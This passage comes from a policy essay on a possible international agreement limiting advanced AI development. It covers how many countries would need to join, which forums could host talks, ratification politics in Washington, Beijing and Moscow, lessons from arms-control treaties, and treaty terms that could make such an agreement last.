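An agreement between the United States and China alone might therefore hold for about two years, assuming another country or company could gather a tenth of their compute. MIRI similarly estimates that developers in a third country would need a couple of years. The two governments could use that time to recruit others, but only if they began at once.

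About ten participants could make the delay longer. The obvious ones are the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Britain, the EU, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. If they cut off new chips and limited outsiders to a hundredth of the group's compute, the delay would last about four years. India and Russia, which would be outside the group, already have thousands of chips, and India in particular might not stay within that limit for long.

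After about six years, a training run a thousand times smaller would be enough, and many of the 24 countries with suitable chips could carry one out. A permanent ban would then need almost every state to take part, or some way to stop better training methods from spreading. Supporters of universal membership are right about this, but their argument does not require every state to join at the start. The Montreal Protocol took more than twenty years to include every country.

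Less ambitious agreements need fewer participants. The United States and China can run an incident channel by themselves, and a shared set of tests becomes useful once the main developers take them.

### Where they could meet

None of the existing forums brings together every state that an agreement would need.

| Forum | Missing | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | In 2026, India, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Bind every UN member, unless one of five states casts a veto |
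| G7 | China, India, Russia, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf states | Agree on tests among allies |
| G20 | Taiwan and the UAE, with the Netherlands present only through the EU | Give wide political backing by consensus |
| APEC (the Asia-Pacific economic forum) | India, Britain, the EU and the Gulf states | Bring China and Taiwan into the same room |
| Quad | China, Russia, South Korea, Taiwan, the Gulf states and all of Europe | Fund AI projects and coordinate supply |
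| BRICS (a group of large developing countries) | The United States, Britain, the EU and all four chip suppliers | Win support from developing countries |
| United States and China | Everyone else | Settle the main bargain |

Taiwan belongs to APEC as "Chinese Taipei", so the United States, China and three of the four main chip suppliers could discuss supply there without anyone recognising Taiwan as a state. APEC's decisions are not binding, but its leaders, including Xi, endorsed a joint AI initiative in South Korea in 2025, and the United States agreed to it.

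The Quad's foreign ministers, by contrast, announced an AI Accelerator in Atlanta on 31 October. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, confirms that the four leaders welcomed its progress in Manila on 17 November. According to The Tribune's *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans*, the four countries are ready to provide more than $85 million to expand access to trusted technology, partly through the Accelerator, and will look for weak points in the supply of chips and AI hardware. The United States calls it the Quad SI Accelerator, so the ministers added a footnote explaining that "Super Intelligence" means artificial intelligence in the other three countries.

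Republic World's *Quad Leaders Oppose Unilateral Actions, Announce New Maritime Surveillance And Cybersecurity Initiatives* lists the Accelerator's purposes as access, deployment and technical assistance. None of these would restrain a developer. According to SunStar's *Quad leaders discuss Indo-Pacific security, AI* (2026), Trump told the meeting that countries which "share the same values and common interests" should lead the technology. Two days later he talked to Xi in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control. China would not accept rules from the Quad. When Quad ministers met in May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it opposed "forming exclusive groupings", according to The Tribune.

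The next large gathering is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, which Trump will host at his family's golf resort near Miami. *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio expects 34 countries, including 12 to 14 observers. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF (2026). The State Department had said the same on 12 November, but Beijing had not yet confirmed it when Diario Las Américas published *Cumbre del G20 en Doral* later that month. Business Standard's *Modi a great leader, has done fantastic job* (2026) calls Modi's visit likely.

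Putin will not attend the G20 summit in Miami. The Kremlin announced on 4 December that his foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, would lead the Russian delegation (RIA Novosti's *Делегацию России на саммите G20 в Майами возглавит Лавров* (2026)). Putin last went to a G20 summit in person in 2019, according to Expert's *Сергей Лавров возглавит делегацию России на саммите G20 в США*, so his absence is little evidence of his views on AI. Lavrov can accept or reject a declaration, but he is less likely than Putin to make a new offer on the spot.

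South Africa, a full member, will also be missing, because the United States did not invite it to any meeting during the American presidency of the G20. The exclusion came after Rubio accused its government of obstructing negotiations and pursuing a radical agenda (Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*). Countries from outside the G20 will have little influence, since Trump expects their leaders to attend "more or less in a non-speaking form" (ETV Bharat's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit*, 2026). These limits on participation would make it hard for the United States to claim that an agreement reached at the summit had the world's support.

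AI is on the programme of the G20 summit in Miami, mainly as a source of growth. NDTV Profit describes it as one of three themes, along with deregulation and energy, after the United States cut the G20's sixteen working groups to four. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports that two delegates said in July that American negotiators wanted to confine the leaders' declaration to immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". One complained that the negotiators were treating the summit as "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi".

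When Trump and Xi meet there, the leaders of Japan, South Korea, India and the EU should be nearby, which may be what makes the setting useful for an AI agreement. If Trump and Xi wanted their help with chip exports or a common test, they could ask the same day, though Taiwan would have to hear about it afterwards.

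## Whether an agreement would last

Trump and Xi could reach an AI agreement in Miami and it could still fail, because the US Senate might not approve it or the next president might withdraw from it. If an AI agreement collapsed, the harm could also come unusually quickly. A country that left a ban on superintelligence might need only months to build it, whereas a country that leaves a climate agreement worsens a problem that builds up over decades.

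### Approval in Washington

The history of the SALT II nuclear arms treaty suggests that rivals can observe limits that aren't legally binding, as long as both find it convenient. A US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. In June 1979 Carter sent SALT II to the Senate, where critics already thought it favoured Moscow. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, which never resumed. Both governments still kept roughly to the treaty's limits until 1986, when Reagan accused the Soviets of cheating and abandoned the limits.

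In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting commitments for developing countries in the same period. Negotiators agreed on that kind of treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, in December. Bill Clinton's government signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Senators would almost certainly demand that an AI treaty bind China as tightly as the United States.

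Presidents usually avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require by making executive agreements instead. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress, cites an estimate that executive agreements make up more than 90 percent of American international agreements.

| Form | Who approves it in Washington | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | In practice the president, after any notice period |
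| Executive agreement backed by Congress | Majorities in both houses | Depends on the law that approved it |
| Executive agreement by the president alone | The president | The president |
| Political commitment | The president | The president, at any time |

Both houses of Congress can approve an agreement by simple majority, as ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains, although the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate first. Congress approved the first US-Soviet limits on long-range missile launchers this way in 1972. This is probably the most realistic route for a binding AI agreement.

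A president acting alone can agree to exchange warnings or compare tests, but a limit on training would be much harder to adopt without Congress. A 1961 law bars the president from limiting American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or new legislation, and no court has decided whether a general-purpose AI model could count as an armament. The president would also need legal power to make a company stop training, and Mulligan notes that an agreement made by the president alone generally can't override an act of Congress on a subject the Constitution gives to Congress.

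### What the Democrats' victory changes

Republicans held the Senate 53 to 47 before the November 2026 elections, according to Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). The day after the vote, The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reported 54 seats for the Democrats and their allies and 44 for the Republicans, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided. If every Democrat supported an AI treaty, it would need 11 to 13 Republican votes in the new Senate, compared with 20 in the old one.

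From January the Democrats will run the committees and decide which bills and treaties come to a vote. They could pass a law requiring AI companies to report accidents, which the incident channel with China needs. Trump could veto it, and Prothom Alo's *Democrats take US Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump* reports that he has already threatened to veto any "insane" bills. But the Democrats could add the requirement to a budget he wanted to sign.

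Senate Democrats can't negotiate with Beijing, because the Supreme Court has held that only the president may negotiate treaties. They also disagree about what to ask for. In September seventeen of them urged Trump to seek a formal agreement with China that both sides could verify, and to consider a mutual pause in AI development. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that their leader, Chuck Schumer, was at the same time pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American chips. The two demands are compatible in principle, but restricting chips would take away the most valuable thing the United States could offer in exchange for a pause.

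A few Republicans are worried about AI too. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass an AI Emergency Button Act without a formal vote. A single senator can block a bill under that procedure, so the result is little evidence of how many would have supported it.

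A Republican president with a Democratic Senate may be the best combination for approving a treaty with a rival. Reagan was in that position in 1988, when the Senate approved the INF Treaty 93 to 5. His own party found it hard to call him soft on Moscow, and most Democrats wanted arms control. Obama had a harder time with New START in 2010, winning over 13 Republicans only after promising about $85 billion for the nuclear weapons complex over ten years. If Trump wanted an AI treaty, he could probably get it through the Senate more easily than a Democratic successor could.

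### Approval in Beijing and Moscow

In China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties, and the government can approve lesser agreements itself. The Communist Party's leaders control both, so the committee would be very unlikely to reject a treaty that Xi had signed. China has still not ratified the nuclear test ban it signed in 1996, apparently because its leaders are waiting for the United States to ratify it first.

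In Russia, a treaty needs a majority in each house of parliament and then the president's signature. Boris Yeltsin signed the START II arms treaty in January 1993, but the lower house, the Duma, did not approve it until April 2000. Parliament is far more obedient under Putin, and in January 2021 both houses approved a five-year extension of New START in a single day.

Xi or Putin could therefore bring a treaty into force much faster than an American president, but they could also abandon it just as fast, since no legislature, court or free press would hold them to account.

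### How the United States has left agreements

American presidents have ended several major agreements since 2001:

| Agreement | US exit | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | June 2002 | It prevented defences against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea | Russia abandoned START II the next day |
| Iran nuclear deal | May 2018 | It left out missiles, and some limits would expire | US sanctions returned, and Iran began breaking the limits a year later |
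| INF Treaty | August 2019 | Russia had broken it, and it did not bind China | The United States tested a missile of a banned type 16 days later |
| Paris Agreement | November 2020 | It hurt the US economy and favoured other countries | No other member left, and Joe Biden rejoined after 107 days |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | January 2026 | Much the same | The United States is still outside |

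Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is the strongest evidence that ratification might not protect an AI treaty. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and it had lasted thirty years, but Bush ended it with six months' notice and no vote in Congress. The Constitution doesn't say who may end a treaty, and when Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court refused to settle the question. In 2023 Congress passed a law barring presidents from leaving NATO without congressional approval. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way, though a president might well challenge the law in court.

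The Iran deal was a political commitment, so Trump could leave it at once. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year, hoping the Europeans would make up for the lost trade. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent and much closer to the 90 percent or so used in weapons. A country that had paused its AI programme would probably not wait a year for a rival to return to the agreement.

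China has noticed the American record of failing to ratify treaties and withdrawing from them. If Washington offered chips in return for a Chinese halt, Beijing would have to consider that a new president could stop the shipments in January 2029. Carrying out the bargain in small instalments, as Jervis recommends, would limit what China could lose. The Belfer Center's *How American Treaty Behavior Threatens National Security* traces this record to the American system of government, so a more reliable president would solve only part of the problem.

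### New START and China's objection

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). The treaty ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, which both governments had already used. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them.

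In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but the Kremlin said his government never officially replied. WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that Washington accused Russia of breaking the inspection rules but never of exceeding the limits. Hours after the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a new, better one.

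*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months ended in August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were not talking (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The limits thus disappeared even though neither government had proposed to exceed them.

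Trump wanted China in the next treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, said that a treaty with "only one nuclear power" was no longer appropriate. Russia replied that it would join wider talks only if Britain and France did too (CNA's *US calls for new multilateral arms control agreement* (2026)), but neither government could bring in the countries the other wanted.

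According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026), China has refused three-way talks with the United States and Russia since 2019 and proposes that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Its Foreign Ministry said in February that its forces were on "a totally different scale" from those of the other two countries. China has about 600 warheads, and Tandon (2026), in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, cites an estimate that it has added about 100 a year since 2023. At that rate it would need more than forty years to reach 5,000. A freeze would therefore make China's inferiority permanent, and inspections would help a much stronger rival find the weapons it would want to destroy first.

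Whether China could make the same argument about AI depends on what an agreement limits. Its best models are only months behind the American ones, so a limit on what models may do, or on the size of a training run, would affect the two countries almost equally. The gap in chips is much wider. The United States has received more than seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, which is close to its eight-to-one advantage in warheads. If negotiators proposed to freeze each country's stock of chips, China could object on nearly the same grounds as it does with nuclear weapons.

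China's nuclear weapons give it some security without matching the American arsenal, because a few hundred warheads are enough to deter an attack. A country that comes second in a race to superintelligence may have no such protection. China therefore has more reason to catch up in AI than in nuclear weapons, but also more to gain from an agreement that stops the leader. Its government has been willing to discuss AI with Washington, though it still refuses to discuss the size of its nuclear arsenal.

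A ban on superintelligence would have an advantage over any nuclear treaty because nobody would have to give up something they already owned. Kang reports that Trump said in Shenzhen, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them." Trump was explaining why disarmament is difficult, but supporters of a ban could use the same point to argue for acting early.

### Which treaties work

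The largest statistical study of treaties is not encouraging. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for every study that had measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. They found 224, and 82 of these gave enough detail to combine. One of the researchers, Mathieu Poirier, put the number of treaties at 53 in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

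Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. The researchers found no significant overall benefit from treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises or the sea. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, and the studies associated it with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

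Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, made treaties more effective. Rules on transparency, oversight and complaints made no measurable difference. This is a warning for negotiators who concentrate on verification, because detecting a forbidden training run achieves little if the state responsible faces no penalty.

Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also seemed to do better. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries, which fits the argument for beginning with the United States and China. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the effects were largest when measured at signing, much smaller at ratification and absent once a treaty took effect. He and Poirier think the attention and contact during negotiations may matter more than the law that follows.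 Another explanation is that governments sign when they have already started to change. Chinese commercial hacking, for example, was falling a year before Xi promised to stop it.

Negotiators of an AI treaty should not rely too heavily on these results. The study left out agreements between two countries, such as SALT, the INF Treaty and New START. Averages can also obscure individual successes like the Montreal Protocol. And governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case adding penalties to an AI treaty would not make it as effective as those treaties. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway.

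### Terms that could help an AI agreement last

An AI agreement has to change quickly to stay useful. Treaties usually allow for this by putting technical details in an annex that members can change without ratifying the whole treaty again. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing members can speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers. The change binds all members about six months later, including those that voted against it.

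Even this kind of procedure can be too slow for AI. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention then added Novichok agents to the convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If the compute needed for a given AI ability fell to a third of its level each year, it would fall to about a twelfth in 27 months.

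Negotiators could deal with this by making a lower limit the default when members can't agree. The treaty could lower the limit automatically every few months unless both Washington and Beijing voted to keep it. If lowering it required every member's vote, one state could make the limit useless by doing nothing. The US Senate might object to approving a limit that would keep changing, but it would at least know the formula in advance.

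Review conferences are too infrequent to keep limits on compute up to date. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold one every five years, and those of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed text. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. A yearly meeting of ministers could still help settle disputes that technical staff cannot, such as whether to ease the limits because research has made AI safer.

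New START shows the danger of a fixed end date. Both governments were within the treaty's limits, but the limits expired because the two governments failed to act. An AI agreement could renew automatically every two years unless a member objected. Critics who fear a permanent ban would then have a regular chance to end it, and it would not lapse through neglect.

Notice periods give the other members time to react, but only if the departing state keeps to the rules in the meantime. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed to have served all but one day of it in 1993, before suspending its first withdrawal. Even three months would be very short for an AI agreement, because a company can train a large model in that time. A year would be safer, with inspectors staying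 in the data centres until the last day. That would limit the freedom of the United States and China to leave in an emergency, so they may well insist on a shorter period.

Automatic penalties are attractive because nobody has to organise a vote against a powerful country. Under the Iran deal, for example, if a participant complained that Iran was breaking the terms, UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions formally returned, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. The deal had no comparable penalty for the United States when it left.

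An AI agreement would have the same weakness. Its members could cut off chips to most countries that cheated or left, but not to the United States, which controls much of the supply. The United States and China could each still threaten to resume the AI race if the other left, and that is probably the only penalty both would take seriously.

Benefits for companies may do more to keep the United States in an agreement. In September 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 for the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which cuts the use of powerful greenhouse gases in refrigerators and air conditioners. Twenty-one Republicans supported it, two years after Trump withdrew the country from the Paris Agreement. American manufacturers had invested in substitutes and wanted to sell them abroad. A testing agreement could win similar support from AI developers that had already paid for safety tests and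 wanted their competitors to face the same cost. Businesses would resist much less if a president wanted to withdraw from a ban on training larger models.
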